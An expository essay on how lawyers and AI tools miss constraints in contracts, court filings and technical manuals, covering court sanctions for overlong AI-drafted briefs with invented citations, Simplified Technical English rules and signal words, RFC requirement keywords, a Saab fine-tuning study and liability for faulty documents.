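Lawyers also produce unreliable drafts, and the LegalBenchmarks.ai scores are the best evidence of this. Experienced lawyers produced an unreliable first draft in 43% of tasks, about as often as the average AI tool. They spent just under 13 minutes on each task and might have done better with the time they would take over an important deal, but lawyers in practice are often short of time too.

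Human omissions can also be very expensive. Roy Choudhury and colleagues cite *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, in which a construction contract lacked a waiver of consequential damages (indirect losses such as lost profits). The omission led to $14.5 million in liability, more than twenty times the contract's fee.

Errors also remain in signed contracts. In *Humans Hallucinate Too. 60% of SEC-Filed Contracts Contain Errors*, Spellbook found at least one drafting issue in 60% of 3,019 contracts that more than 500 public companies filed with the US securities regulator between 2005 and 2026. One loan agreement capped borrowing at "One Million Five-Hundred Sixty Thousand Dollars" in words and at $1,750,000 in figures. Another contract required every dispute to go to the Texas courts, then immediately afterward required every dispute to go to binding arbitration.

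Spellbook sells AI software for reviewing contracts, so it has a commercial interest in finding many human errors. It used its own product to count the issues, though it says it ran the software in a conservative mode that flags fewer issues than usual. It also treats every error as human, but lawyers may have used AI to draft some of the most recent contracts.

Most of the issues were minor. Of the 3,661 that Spellbook counted, it rated 94 as high-risk, meaning that they made the agreement substantially worse for at least one party. That is about one issue in 40, or three for every 100 contracts. The press release for the same research, Spellbook's *Humans Hallucinate too. 60% of Public Company Contracts Contain Errors* (2026), puts the high-risk share at 40%, apparently because someone misread "one in 40". Carolino (2026), in *Analysis of over 3,000 contracts finds 60 percent had drafting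 errors*, gives the share as 2.5%.

Spellbook's three high-risk issues per 100 contracts and Narayanan and Singh's 23 Level 4 clauses per 100 do not show that people draft far better than models. Spellbook counted errors in whole contracts that both sides had negotiated and signed, while Narayanan and Singh graded single clauses that nobody had edited. The two studies also defined a serious defect differently. A fair comparison for Spellbook's figure would be model-drafted contracts that lawyers had reviewed and signed off on, and neither study includes any.

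The objection is right about first drafts, where the better tools of 2025 were at least as reliable as the average lawyer in the test. But lawyers and tools did not always make the same mistakes. LawNext reports that the lawyers were better at interpreting what a client wanted and at combining several sources, while the tools were more consistent in routine drafting. A partner who knows what mistakes junior colleagues tend to make may not know what to check for in a model's draft.

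Lawyers who drafted with AI tools produced a reliable draft 61.5% of the time, according to Artificial Lawyer. That is about five percentage points better than lawyers alone, but more than one in three first drafts were still unreliable.

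## What happens when a court filing or official form breaks a length or format rule?

A lawyer who asks for a contract clause of at most 150 words can still accept one of 160. Court papers and official forms allow less freedom, because someone else often enforces the rules. Some of these rules are strict, and others are closer to recommendations.

| Document | Limit | What can happen after a breach |
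|---|---|---|
| Main brief in a US federal appeal | 30 pages, or 13,000 words with a certificate | The court decides whether to accept the brief |
| Brief in the federal trial court in Chicago | 15 pages, unless the court allows more | The court may strike the brief, meaning that it disregards it |
| US patent abstract | Preferably no more than 150 words | The examiner asks for a corrected abstract |
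| EU key information document | Three sides of A4 paper, with fixed headings | The regulator can ban the document and fine the company |

### Limits on briefs, patent abstracts and investment documents

Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 32 governs the form of briefs, the written arguments that parties file in US federal appeals. The Second Circuit publishes the text as *FRAP 32. Form of Briefs, Appendices, and Other Papers*. A main brief may be up to 30 pages long, or longer if it contains no more than 13,000 words. In the double-spaced, 14-point type that the rule requires for ordinary fonts, 13,000 words fill far more than 30 pages. A party that relies on the word limit therefore gets more room but must attach a certificate stating the word count.

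The rule also defines what counts toward the limit, which the prompt for the warranty disclaimer left open. Headings, footnotes and quotations count, while the cover page, the tables of contents and citations, and the signature block do not. Whoever prepares the certificate may rely on the word processor's count. The drafting model's own count is too unreliable for this.

Editing a brief after certifying its length can make an accurate certificate false. If a lawyer certifies a brief at 12,900 words and then has a model strengthen one argument, adding 300 words, the brief is 200 words over the 13,000-word limit and the certificate misstates its length.

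Rule 32 sets no penalty for these violations. Federal appeals courts must accept documents that meet its form requirements and may accept documents that don't, so the consequence of a violation depends on the court.

The rule for US patent abstracts, the short summaries that let readers see quickly what an invention is, sets a preferred length rather than a strict limit. An earlier version said that an abstract could not exceed 150 words. The current version, quoted in the US patent office's manual for examiners, says "preferably not exceeding 150 words". The change is easy to miss because another chapter of the manual still describes 150 words as the maximum in US practice.

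The manual's guidelines for abstracts resemble a prompt with many constraints. The abstract should be a single paragraph of 50 to 150 words and at most 15 lines, on a separate sheet under a set heading. It should avoid claim language such as "means" and "said", and openings such as "This disclosure concerns". It should not repeat information from the title, praise the invention or compare it with earlier ones.

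If a patent abstract is too long, the examiner objects and requires a corrected one. If the application is otherwise ready for approval, the examiner generally makes the changes and asks the applicant to authorize them. Correcting an abstract can introduce "new matter", meaning content that the original application did not disclose, and the USPTO tells examiners to check any new or amended abstract for it. For example, a model that cuts a 170-word abstract to 140 words might replace "a metal spring" with "a flexible element", which has a broader meaning and could be a more serious problem than exceeding the limit by 20 words.

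In the EU, companies that offer packaged investment products to the public, such as funds, must publish a key information document for each one. Regulation 1286/2014, as originally adopted, limits this document to three sides of A4 paper when printed. It also prescribes the section headings, most of them questions such as "What are the costs?" and "How can I complain?". National regulators can prohibit a document that breaks these requirements and order a new version. They can also suspend sales of the product and impose fines, which for a company can run to millions of euros. If a model reworded the headings, the document would break the regulation, even if investors found the new headings clearer.

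### *Obi v. Cook County*: 21 pages against a limit of 15

Ifeoma Obi, who had no lawyer, sued Cook County, Illinois, and several other defendants in the federal trial court in Chicago. The court dismissed her complaint on November 18, 2025. Twelve days later she filed an AI-generated motion asking it to change the judgment. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Opinion and Order* (2026), dated April 7, addresses that motion and her two replies, which were also AI-generated.

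The court's Local Rule 7.1 limits a motion or brief to 15 pages unless the court has approved more. A longer brief must include a table of contents and a table of cases, and the court may strike a brief that doesn't comply. Obi had not asked for permission or included a table of contents.

| Paper | Pages as filed, single-spaced | Pages when double-spaced |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | 10.5 | 21 |
| First reply | 23 | 46 |
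| Second reply | 13 | 26 |

The court used the double-spaced figures. Both the motion and the second reply would have passed a check of page count alone, because they were under 15 pages as filed. A page limit does little to control length without rules on spacing and type size. The motion was also poorly laid out, with a core argument that ran for six pages in a single paragraph.

Chief Judge Virginia Kendall struck the motion and both replies. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 59(e), a party has 28 days after judgment to file such a motion. That period had long passed by April, so Obi could not simply file a shorter version.

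According to the opinion, however, excessive length alone would probably not have had this result. The court would normally have overlooked the breach and read Obi's papers because she was representing herself. It refused because of what it called her "egregious, repeated, and ongoing" violations of Rule 11, which requires people who file court papers to make a reasonable inquiry into the law and facts behind them. Her motion cited a case that does not exist, *Andrade v. Arby Concessions*, and quoted a sentence that was not in the court's own earlier order. A chart in the court record lists 13 invented cases, quotations and statements of law. The court had let an earlier brief pass even though it contained at least 17 such fabrications.

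The missing tables mattered partly for the same reason. The court called the lack of a table of contents a problem because so many of the citations were fictitious. A table of cases lists every cited decision in one place, so an opponent or a clerk can look them up one after another. Following the format rule would have made the invented citations easier to find.

The court writes twice in its opinion that it sanctions Obi $9,750 for breaking Rule 11, but in the conclusion it orders her to pay $5,000, and it doesn't explain the difference. The $5,000 figure is safer to cite because the conclusion contains the payment order.

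### *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*: a false word count among invented cases

In the second case, Joanne Couvrette sued two of her brothers in federal court over a winery in Oregon. Her lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, practiced in California, so the court's rules required him to work with a local lawyer, Timothy Murphy.

In December 2024, after an earlier breach of its local rules, the court warned the parties that further violations could lead to dismissal and encouraged Murphy to help prevent them. On January 31, 2025, Couvrette's side filed a motion for summary judgment, which asks a judge to decide a case without a trial. According to the later order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *$14K Sanction for Local Counsel's Not Meaningfully Supervising Out-of-Jurisdiction Counsel* (2026), the motion included a false certification that it contained fewer than 11,000 words. It also broke the rules on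 attaching exhibits and declarations and on citing facts.

The motion also cited two cases that do not exist. Two later briefs added 13 more, along with fabricated quotations. When the other side objected, Brigandi filed amended briefs that removed the invented cases but kept the statements of law that had relied on them. Judge Mark Clarke called this an attempted cover-up. He described the case as "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume" in an opinion quoted in the ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*.

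The penalties came in two orders. News reports round the sums or merge the dates, but Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, cites the orders page by page in *Oregon AI Sanction*.

| Date of order | What the court ordered |
|---|---|
| December 12, 2025 | Struck the summary judgment briefs, dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for good, and fined Brigandi $15,500 |
| March 23, 2026 | Set the defendants' legal fees at $94,704.38, with Brigandi to pay $80,498.72 and Murphy $14,205.66 |

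The two lawyers thus owed $110,204.38 in total. The case continues. The court later ruled against the plaintiffs on a counterclaim, and they appealed in July 2026. (The UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* dates the sanctions case to March 30, 2026, which Vaquill gives as the date of the counterclaim ruling.)

### How much did the length and format breaches matter?

In Couvrette, the fine can be broken down exactly. The court charged $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each of eight fabricated quotations that it attributed to real sources:

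$$15 \times \$500 + 8 \times \$1{,}000 = \$15{,}500$$

That leaves nothing for the false word count or the badly attached exhibits. The fee award is harder to divide because it covered costs resulting from the summary judgment briefing, which may include time the defendants' lawyers spent on the other breaches.

The rule breaches may have contributed more to the dismissal. *Use of AI-hallucinated cases results in $100K in penalties and dismissal* (Thiele, 2026) notes that the court used its earlier warning about the local rules as an alternative ground for dismissing the claims. But the fabricated citations also broke a local rule, so the alternative ground didn't rest on word counts and exhibits alone.

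The false certificate most clearly affected Murphy, who argued that nobody had told him to check Brigandi's work. The court answered that it had warned him about the local rules, and listed the false word count and formatting errors as examples of what had gone wrong afterward. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes the court as saying that local counsel doesn't ordinarily have to verify the lead lawyer's citations. A word count, though, takes a few seconds to check. The small breaches helped show that Murphy hadn't supervised the work, and he had to pay 15% of the fees.

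How the lawyers reacted also affected the outcome. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* contrasts Couvrette with another case in the same district, in which a law firm filed two invented citations. The firm promptly admitted the error and took steps to fix it, and the court was satisfied.

Cases without invented citations better show how courts penalize excess length alone. The Obi opinion cites three from the same court. In *Arkeyo v. Saggezza* (2021), the judge read the brief only as far as page 15. In *O'Brien v. United States* (2023), the court struck the excess pages, and in *Nance v. United States* (2023), it struck a whole memorandum for exceeding the limit. Even losing only the last pages can remove an entire argument from a brief.

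The consequences can be worse when a lawyer breaks several rules. The Volokh Conspiracy describes *United States v. Brace*, a 2021 appeal. The trial court had struck the defendant's brief, treated the government's motion as unopposed and ruled for the government, and the appeals court upheld that decision. The lawyer's offenses included overlong briefs, missed deadlines and resistance to handing over evidence. The case predates ChatGPT, and courts can punish a pattern of careless filing even when no AI tool or invented citation is involved.

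### Did a model ignore a limit it was given?

Neither Obi nor Couvrette shows that. The Obi opinion establishes that AI generated the papers but doesn't record what Obi asked for. She may never have mentioned the 15-page limit, perhaps because she didn't know about it. She may also have combined several answers into one document.

In Couvrette, it isn't certain who used the AI tool. The judge pointed to unrebutted evidence that Couvrette herself had probably drafted the briefs with it. Brigandi said in a July 2026 filing that he had never used AI. A person could have typed the false word count or copied the certificate from an older brief.

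The earlier tests showed that models usually stay within upper limits on length, so if a brief is too long, it's more likely that the prompt left out the limit. This is only an inference, because those tests didn't involve court papers and nobody has published the prompts in either case.

Both cases therefore document AI-related filings that broke length and format rules, but they don't show that a model missed a constraint in its prompt. Proving that would require the conversation with the model, which courts have little reason to request. Vaquill quotes a federal appeals court as saying in June 2026 that lawyers break the rules on false citations "at the point of signing and filing", so it generally doesn't matter whether a person or a tool made the error. The same reasoning fits a page limit, which applies no matter how the document was written.

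Collections of AI cases aren't much help in finding AI-drafted filings that broke a length or format rule. The UIC Law Library counts 367 federal cases in 2025 that involved AI errors such as misquotations and fabrications, and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026. A brief that was merely too long would seldom appear in that count, because excess length doesn't suggest that a model wrote it.

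## What can a missed constraint do to a technical document?

While a judge can spend months weighing two readings of a contract, a mechanic who meets an ambiguous maintenance step usually follows one reading, often without noticing the other. Aircraft manufacturers therefore restrict the language of their manuals, including which words writers may use.

Most maintenance manuals now follow Simplified Technical English (STE), a controlled language, which means a restricted form of a natural language with approved words and fixed grammar rules. ASD, the European aerospace and defense association that owns the standard, traces it to a request from airlines, 80% of which came from outside the English-speaking world. At the time, Boeing wrote its manuals in American English and the British Aircraft Corporation in British English, while Fokker's writers worked in a second language, as STEMG's *Frequently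 Asked Questions* recounts. (STEMG is the group that maintains the standard.)

The first version of Simplified Technical English (STE) came out in 1986, and the current one, Issue 9, in January 2025. According to ASD, directives from the US, European and Chinese aviation authorities require STE, so many manuals must use it.

### One word, one meaning

Simplified Technical English (STE) combines 53 writing rules with a dictionary of about 900 approved words. The dictionary also lists about 1,200 words to avoid and suggests replacements. In general, an approved word has one meaning and one part of speech. "Fall" means to move down by gravity, so writers can't use it for a drop in pressure. "Check" is only a noun, so writers can't use the instruction "check the lights" and must ask for a check of the lights instead. STE keeps only one of several synonyms, so writers use "start", never "begin",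 "commence" or "initiate".

Some of these choices would surprise a fluent writer. In an older edition of ASD's *Simplified Technical English* (2017), "follow" means "come after", not "obey", so "Follow the safety instructions" must be written as "Obey the safety instructions". The wrong version is presumably far more common in models' training data. Rana's experiment with forbidden words suggested that a ban is hardest to keep when the banned word is the obvious choice.

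Companies can add their own technical nouns and verbs, such as "shutoff valve", but each thing must keep one name. An instruction can have at most 20 words and a descriptive sentence at most 25. Writers phrase instructions as commands and put only one in each sentence, unless the actions happen at the same time. Any condition the reader needs to know before acting goes first.

A short procedure therefore has to meet many constraints. Suppose a ten-step procedure gives a model fifty chances to break a rule. Even if the model complies 99% of the time and its errors are independent, about four in ten such procedures will contain at least one breach. Most breaches would do no harm. For example, STE bans semicolons, but a stray one won't hurt anyone. However, a dangerous breach can look just as minor on the page as a harmless one.

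### A filter change that reads well

The following invented draft tells a mechanic how to change the oil filter on a hydraulic pump, in the smooth style that models tend to produce.

> Ensure the shutoff valve is closed and relieve the system pressure, checking that the gauge reads zero before the filter bowl is unscrewed. Replace the filter element, after which the bowl should be tightened to 25 Nm and the stop valve slowly opened; the pump can then be restarted.
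>
> CAUTION: Hot oil may still be under pressure.

(Nm stands for newton-metres, a measure of how hard to tighten something.)

An experienced mechanic would probably do this job correctly. But both sentences are longer than 20 words, each contains several instructions, and some phrases could lead to a mistake.

| Wording in the draft | STE rule | What a mechanic could do |
|---|---|---|
| "checking that the gauge reads zero" | No "-ing" verb forms here, and "check" only as a noun | Glance at the gauge while releasing the pressure, but not afterward |
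| "the bowl should be tightened to 25 Nm" | Write instructions as commands | Treat 25 Nm as a recommendation |
| "the stop valve" | One name for one thing | Look for a second valve and leave the shutoff valve closed |
| "CAUTION" | The signal word has to match the risk | Expect damage to the pump, not burns |

A version that follows these rules could read:

> WARNING: RELEASE THE PRESSURE BEFORE YOU REMOVE THE FILTER BOWL. HOT OIL UNDER PRESSURE CAN CAUSE INJURY.
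>
> 1. Close the shutoff valve.
> 2. Release the pressure in the system.
> 3. Make sure that the pressure gauge shows zero.
> 4. Remove the filter bowl.
> 5. Remove the filter element.
> 6. Install a new filter element.
> 7. Install the filter bowl.
> 8. Torque the filter bowl to 25 Nm.
> 9. Open the shutoff valve slowly.
> 10. Start the pump.

A trained STE writer would still look up each word in the dictionary. Writing out the steps one by one also shows that the draft left out the step where the mechanic puts the bowl back before tightening it.

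The new version also moves the safety message to the top. A mechanic following the draft in order would have unscrewed the bowl before reading about the hot oil.

A short program can find the long sentences. It can also find "stop valve", but only if somebody has listed it as a forbidden synonym, as TechScribe's *Term checker rules for ASD-STE100 issue 9* explains for one such tool. Choosing between CAUTION and WARNING requires knowing what the oil can do to a person. The language rules don't prevent wrong numbers, so step 8 would still comply with STE if a model wrote 52 Nm instead of 25 Nm.

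### The oxygen tubes: CAUTION where the danger is death

*Expert in the Loop* (Nieminen, 2025), a master's thesis written with the Swedish aircraft maker Saab, reproduces an example of a wrong signal word from Issue 9 of the standard. The faulty version reads "CAUTION: EXTREME CLEANLINESS OF OXYGEN TUBES IS IMPERATIVE."

In Simplified Technical English, CAUTION means that only machines, tools or equipment are at risk. But oxygen and grease form an explosive mixture, and an explosion can kill, so the approved version starts "WARNING: MAKE SURE THAT THE OXYGEN TUBES ARE FULLY CLEAN" and then explains the danger of explosion, injury and death.

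The faulty message also breaks two other STE rules, since it doesn't start with a command or a condition and doesn't explain the risk. Nothing in it would correct the impression the signal word gives, so a hurried mechanic could reasonably conclude that a slightly greasy tube might ruin a part. The message would pass if the prompt only asked for "a signal word before each hazard".

Signal words also mean different things in different standards. ANSI Z535.6, the US standard for safety messages in product manuals, uses four of them.

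| Worst outcome | STE | ANSI Z535.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury, which will happen unless the reader avoids the hazard | WARNING | DANGER |
| Death or serious injury, which could happen | WARNING | WARNING |
| Minor or moderate injury | WARNING | CAUTION |
| Damage to property only | CAUTION | NOTICE |

CAUTION in an aircraft manual means that no injury is expected, while in a US product manual it means that someone could be hurt. If a user requests "appropriate signal words" without naming a standard, the model has to guess which one applies. Models have learned from both kinds of manual, so they could plausibly mix the two systems in one document. No published test seems to have measured how often they do.

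Reusing text can cause a similar problem. A manufacturer that uses a model to adapt an aerospace procedure for a consumer product has to relabel every CAUTION, so telling the model to "keep the safety messages unchanged" would produce the wrong result.

STEMG notes that in some companies the legal department controls the text of safety messages because of liability concerns, so technical writers must satisfy both the lawyers and STE. A model given both sets of requirements could easily meet one and miss the other. For example, a lawyer might ask for a long list of every possible injury, while STE calls for short sentences.

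### MUST, SHOULD and MAY in internet standards

In internet standards, the exact form of a single word can decide whether software has to do something. The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes these standards in numbered documents called RFCs. RFC 2119, which Scott Bradner wrote in 1997, defines the words that express requirements.

- MUST marks an absolute requirement.
- SHOULD marks something that a programmer can leave out only for a valid reason, after weighing the consequences.
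- MAY marks something truly optional.

RFC 2119 noted that authors often capitalize words such as "must", but left some doubt about whether the lowercase forms had the same force. Barry Leiba settled the question in 2017 with RFC 8174, under which the words have their defined meanings only in capitals and their ordinary English meanings otherwise. A standard that relies on the definitions includes a fixed paragraph citing both RFCs.

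A specification might say, "The server MUST reject an expired certificate." (A certificate is a digital document that helps a program verify the identity of the other party.) If a model changes MUST to lowercase, most people will still read the sentence as an order, but it will no longer have the defined force of a requirement. If the model writes SHOULD instead, a programmer with a good enough reason can accept expired certificates and still comply. A model can also make a remark about speed look like a formal option by capitalizing "may" for emphasis in a sentence such as "this may take several seconds."

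Mittal also found that models tend to omit required capitals when they have a second task. The capitalization instructions applied to whole responses, so the result may not carry over to single words.

An RFC uses "must" for its strongest requirements, but an STE procedure shouldn't use the word that way. Nieminen cites an example of unapproved usage from Issue 9, "The temperature must be adjusted", which STE replaces with "Adjust the temperature". STEMG explains that a sentence such as "The component must be installed" isn't a direct instruction to the reader. Contracts follow a third convention, using "shall" for duties and "may" for permissions. A general instruction to write "clear, firm requirements" would therefore call for different verbs in each of these documents, and a company that uses one prompt template for all of them should expect errors.

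### What EU law requires of a machine's instructions

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, makes instructions part of the product. As adopted and with its dates later corrected, it applies from January 20, 2027, replacing a 2006 directive.

The manufacturer must supply instructions that are clear, understandable and legible, in a language that users can easily understand, as determined by the country concerned. They must also identify the product model they belong to. Annex III lists what the instructions must contain, including the machine's intended use, warnings about likely misuse, the risks that remain despite its safety features, and the maintenance users should carry out. If the machine is for non-professional users, the wording must suit their general level of education.

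Manufacturers can provide the instructions digitally only if users can download and print them and they stay online for the machine's expected lifetime or ten years, whichever is longer. A buyer can ask for a free paper copy at the time of purchase. For machines that non-professionals may use, the essential safety information must be provided on paper.

The regulation doesn't require STE or any particular signal words, whereas the EU rules on investment documents prescribe the headings. A program could confirm that a manual has a section called "Remaining risks", but only someone who knows the machine can tell whether the section omits a risk. The omission leaves no visible gap in the draft, just as a missing exception leaves none in a contract clause.

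A missed name change can also cause trouble. Suppose a manufacturer has a language model adapt the manual for one press to a newer version and tells it to change the name throughout. One leftover mention of the old press could lead a user to the wrong settings. The manufacturer may also be liable for injuries that defective instructions cause, as the next section discusses.

### Accidents in which wording played a part

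Unclear maintenance instructions are a recurring cause of aviation accidents and incidents, according to *From Tradition to Innovation?* (Wang and Friginal, 2025), which cites eight earlier studies. But investigators seldom blame a single word, because an accident usually needs several failures at once.

The crash of ValuJet Flight 592 is a good example. On May 11, 1996, the plane caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Its cargo included chemical oxygen generators, small canisters that get very hot as they produce oxygen for passengers' masks. SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had removed them from other ValuJet aircraft. Many were past their expiry date but unused, so they could still go off.

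William Langewiesche's *The Lessons of ValuJet 592* (1998) describes a work card that told mechanics to put a shipping cap on the firing pin of any oxygen generator that had not been "expended". The mechanics had to distinguish "expended" generators from "expired" ones, and many were expired but not expended. Nobody fitted the caps, and the shipping ticket then described the generators as empty.

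Plainer wording might have helped, since "if the generator can still make oxygen" is hard to confuse with an expiry date. But the confusing word was at most one of several causes. SabreTech had no caps available, and mechanics signed the cards anyway. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed SabreTech's failure to prepare, package and identify the generators properly, along with poor oversight by ValuJet and the lack of a requirement for fire protection in that type of cargo hold.

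In January 1990, Avianca Flight 52 ran out of fuel on its way to New York, and 73 people died. The crew had asked controllers for "priority" but never declared a fuel emergency. The NTSB named the crew's failure to communicate the emergency as part of the probable cause, and listed the lack of standardized, understandable terms for low fuel among the contributing factors. The crew probably thought "priority" sounded urgent enough, but it didn't have the effect "emergency" would have had. A manual that says CAUTION when it should say WARNING can understate a danger in the same way.

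People chose the words in both cases, decades before anyone used a language model to draft a manual. A model's missed constraint could plausibly cause harm, because the same kinds of wording have contributed to accidents before, but no public investigation seems to have traced an accident to a manual written by a model.

### How well do models write STE?

Older text generators could enforce a restricted vocabulary more reliably than language models can. *Automatic Generation of Technical Documentation* (1994) describes how developers could program the approved vocabulary and grammar into a system, which would then apply the rules automatically. Such a system can't write "initiate" if its dictionary contains only "start". Asking a language model for Simplified Technical English (STE) makes unapproved words less likely but doesn't rule them out.

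Early results were mixed. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Robots Write Effective Instructions?*, researchers compared ChatGPT's instructions for taking a COVID-19 test with the manufacturer's, and judged the manufacturer's better in most ways. *SPECIALEX* (Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi, 2024) tested 15 models on the 2017 edition of the Simplified Technical English dictionary. The prompts gave the relevant restriction on a word and five examples. GPT-4o did best, averaging 82% on ten tasks. It scored 92% to 97% when writing new text around a given word, but only 48% to 75% when rewriting text that used a word wrongly.

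That gap matters because a company with old manuals mostly needs them rewritten. But the test covered only the use of individual words, not STE's rules on phrasing. GPT-4 also graded whether models had used words with their approved meanings. The models are now obsolete, so the scores are only of historical interest.

### The Saab experiment

Nieminen's thesis has the advantage that professional technical writers judged the results. At Saab, which makes the Gripen fighter, these writers turn engineers' source documents into maintenance publications that follow STE. Nieminen fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model with seven billion parameters, by training it further on examples of this work. Three of the writers helped prepare the examples.

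Six writers then ranked three versions of each answer without knowing which came from the original model, the fine-tuned model or a human expert. They preferred the fine-tuned model's version to the original model's in 45 of 66 comparisons (68%).

| What the writers judged | Comparisons | Fine-tuned model preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, with no set criterion | 12 | 12 |
| Following STE | 18 | 13 |
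| General accuracy | 18 | 10 |
| Helpfulness | 12 | 7 |
| Format | 6 | 3 |

The thesis doesn't report the first row separately, but it follows from the total. Those 12 comparisons came from only two prompts, which all six writers ranked, so the clean sweep is weaker evidence than it looks. The fine-tuned model won 33 of the other 54 comparisons, or 61%.

The STE result fits the comments of the writers, who praised the fine-tuned model's short, direct sentences and approved words. The original model kept replacing plain verbs with grander ones, such as "initiate" for "start" and "terminate" for "stop". But there were only 18 comparisons, and if the two models were equally good, the fine-tuned one would still win 13 or more about 5% of the time by chance.

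Fine-tuning also made the model worse at following one constraint. The original model usually set out the work in separate steps, while the fine-tuned one tended to write a solid paragraph. The writers split evenly when asked to judge format, perhaps because some cared more about wrong words than layout.

The omissions are more worrying. One of the fine-tuned model's answers left out a safety step from the beginning of the source text, and another left out a section on recommended torque values. A writer said of one output that the STE was good but some of the meaning was lost. A checker that looked only at language would have passed these texts, because leaving out a step doesn't break any rule about words or sentences.

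The original model added parts to install that the source didn't mention, and it sometimes named the wrong aircraft, such as the American A-10. These errors were hallucinations by the definition in the first section, while the missing safety step was a missed constraint. Either kind of error could mislead a mechanic, but only the hallucinations appear on the page, where the mechanic could question them.

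The writers found faults in the human texts too. Some published Saab procedures put two steps in one sentence, or used "Do a leak check" in one place and "Do a check for leaks" in another. The writers ranked the human version first in 8 of the 18 STE comparisons and the fine-tuned model's version first in 9. The model's first-ranked texts scored an average of only 3.3 out of 5, so the best version was often mediocre.

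Some of the work Saab's writers do isn't about language. An engineer working from an older drawing may write that the mechanic should remove screw 5, when the current publication calls the same part screw 6. However well a model writes, it will get the step wrong if it copies the engineer's number.

### When simpler text loses information

A rewrite can also change a claim without dropping a whole step. Isaac (2026), in *A 1980s Airline Repair guide may be a cure for AI Slop*, had Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, rewrite a marketing text about AI in finance using instructions based on STE. The result was shorter and clearer, but it changed the description of an unexplained lending decision from "potentially a legal liability" to "a legal liability". It also turned an example of a trading system that can't explain why it flagged a transaction into a statement that an AI trading system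 can't do so.

STE isn't intended for marketing text, and this is one informal trial. In a manual, though, the same kind of change could turn "the valve can stick in cold weather" into "the valve sticks". It could also understate a danger by deleting the condition under which a step is unsafe.

Human writers run this risk too. Some of the research Wang and Friginal review found that simplifying texts for language learners removed qualifying details, or cut the links between ideas by splitting long sentences. Common words can also be harder to interpret because they tend to have several meanings. STE's dictionary deals with this by allowing one meaning for each word, but a mechanic who has never studied the dictionary may not know which meaning is allowed.

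Wang and Friginal compared 8.2 million words of manuals for two generations of one airliner, with text dating from before 1990 to 2024. The newer manuals were plainer and more accessible, but they conclude that simplification can remove features that help people understand a text. The comparison can't isolate the effect of Simplified Technical English (STE), because much else changed over those decades, including the aircraft. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a text is safe to use just because it satisfies every language rule.

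### Checking the checkers

In June 2026, STEMG, which maintains the standard, published a position paper, *ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It lists automated STE checks among the potential benefits of AI, "but currently with varying levels of accuracy", and gives no figures. It recommends developing benchmarks for AI writing and translation in STE. Until those exist, buyers have little evidence for judging a tool, since STEMG doesn't endorse or certify any. The paper holds the human author or organization responsible for the text.

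In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) reach a similar view of safety-critical engineering in general. They find that language models can be very useful but pose significant risk without safeguards, and they warn against both over-relying on them and rejecting them without good reason.

Isaac's post shows how a check can fall short. He had Antigravity build a checker from the text of Issue 9 and tried it on a sentence about removing a hydraulic valve. In that sentence, the technician must make sure that "system pressure has been bled off" and must not use unapproved tools. The checker reported four breaches: a semicolon, a contraction, the word "utilize" and a length of 26 words.

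Those four are correct, but by the rules that TechScribe summarizes, the sentence also uses "starting" as a verb, combines two instructions, phrases neither as a command, and contains "has been bled off", a verb form that STE doesn't allow. The technician's safety depends on that last phrase, and someone who fixed only the four reported breaches could still leave it unclear who has to release the pressure.

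No published test seems to have measured a current frontier model against the full STE standard. Today's models are far stronger than the one Nieminen used and can keep the whole dictionary in context while they write, so they probably choose approved words much more reliably. The closest recent evidence is HANDBOOK.md, Surge AI's test with a long company handbook, where even the best models scored only a little over half. Those were office tasks, where a missed rule doesn't put anyone at risk of burns from hot oil.

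## Who is liable when the document is wrong?

A person who loses money or gets hurt because of a faulty document usually has a claim against someone who used the AI tool, not against the company that built it. Lawyers are responsible to their clients, companies for what they sign or publish, and manufacturers for the instructions they supply. Claims against AI developers are newer, and no court seems to have made a developer pay for a defective contract or manual.

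The kind of loss often matters more than who made the mistake. A badly drafted contract usually causes pure economic loss, meaning lost money without injury or property damage. A mechanic who follows a bad maintenance procedure can be burned. Product liability law gives injured people strong rights in both the US and the EU, but seldom covers pure economic loss.

### Lawyers and the duty to check

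The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of professional conduct, which US states adopt with changes. On July 29, 2024, its ethics committee applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The opinion is advisory, and state regulators make the binding decisions. According to Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework*, regulators in California, Florida, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania have issued their own opinions or guidance.

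Under Opinion 512, a competent lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of what an AI tool can and can't do, but not technical expertise. A lawyer who relies on a model's draft without suitable review can breach the duty of competence, and the amount of review needed depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers who manage a firm have to set clear policies on AI use and make reasonable efforts to see that everyone follows them.

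The opinion allows some sampling. A lawyer who compares a tool's summaries of a few contracts with the contracts and finds them accurate would not necessarily have to check every summary in a larger set. But sampling works poorly for rare omissions. If a model leaves "merchantability" out of one disclaimer in fifty, a test of 20 disclaimers has a 67% chance of finding nothing wrong ($0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$).

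A lawyer who breaks a professional rule can be disciplined, but the violation doesn't by itself entitle the client to money. To recover money, the client needs a malpractice claim, and generally has to prove that the lawyer owed them a duty, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a measurable loss.

A test that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) gives a rough idea of reasonable care. A person should take a precaution if its burden $B$ is smaller than the probability $P$ of a loss multiplied by the size $L$ of that loss:

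$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose a model omits the word from 2% of disclaimers, 1% of those omissions lead to a dispute, and the average dispute costs the seller $500,000. The expected loss is $0.02 \times 0.01 \times 500{,}000 = 100$ dollars per disclaimer. A one-minute word search by a lawyer who charges $300 an hour costs $5. These figures are invented, and malpractice courts normally rely on expert evidence about what careful lawyers do, not on a formula. But the search would be worth doing even if the expected loss were a tenth as large.

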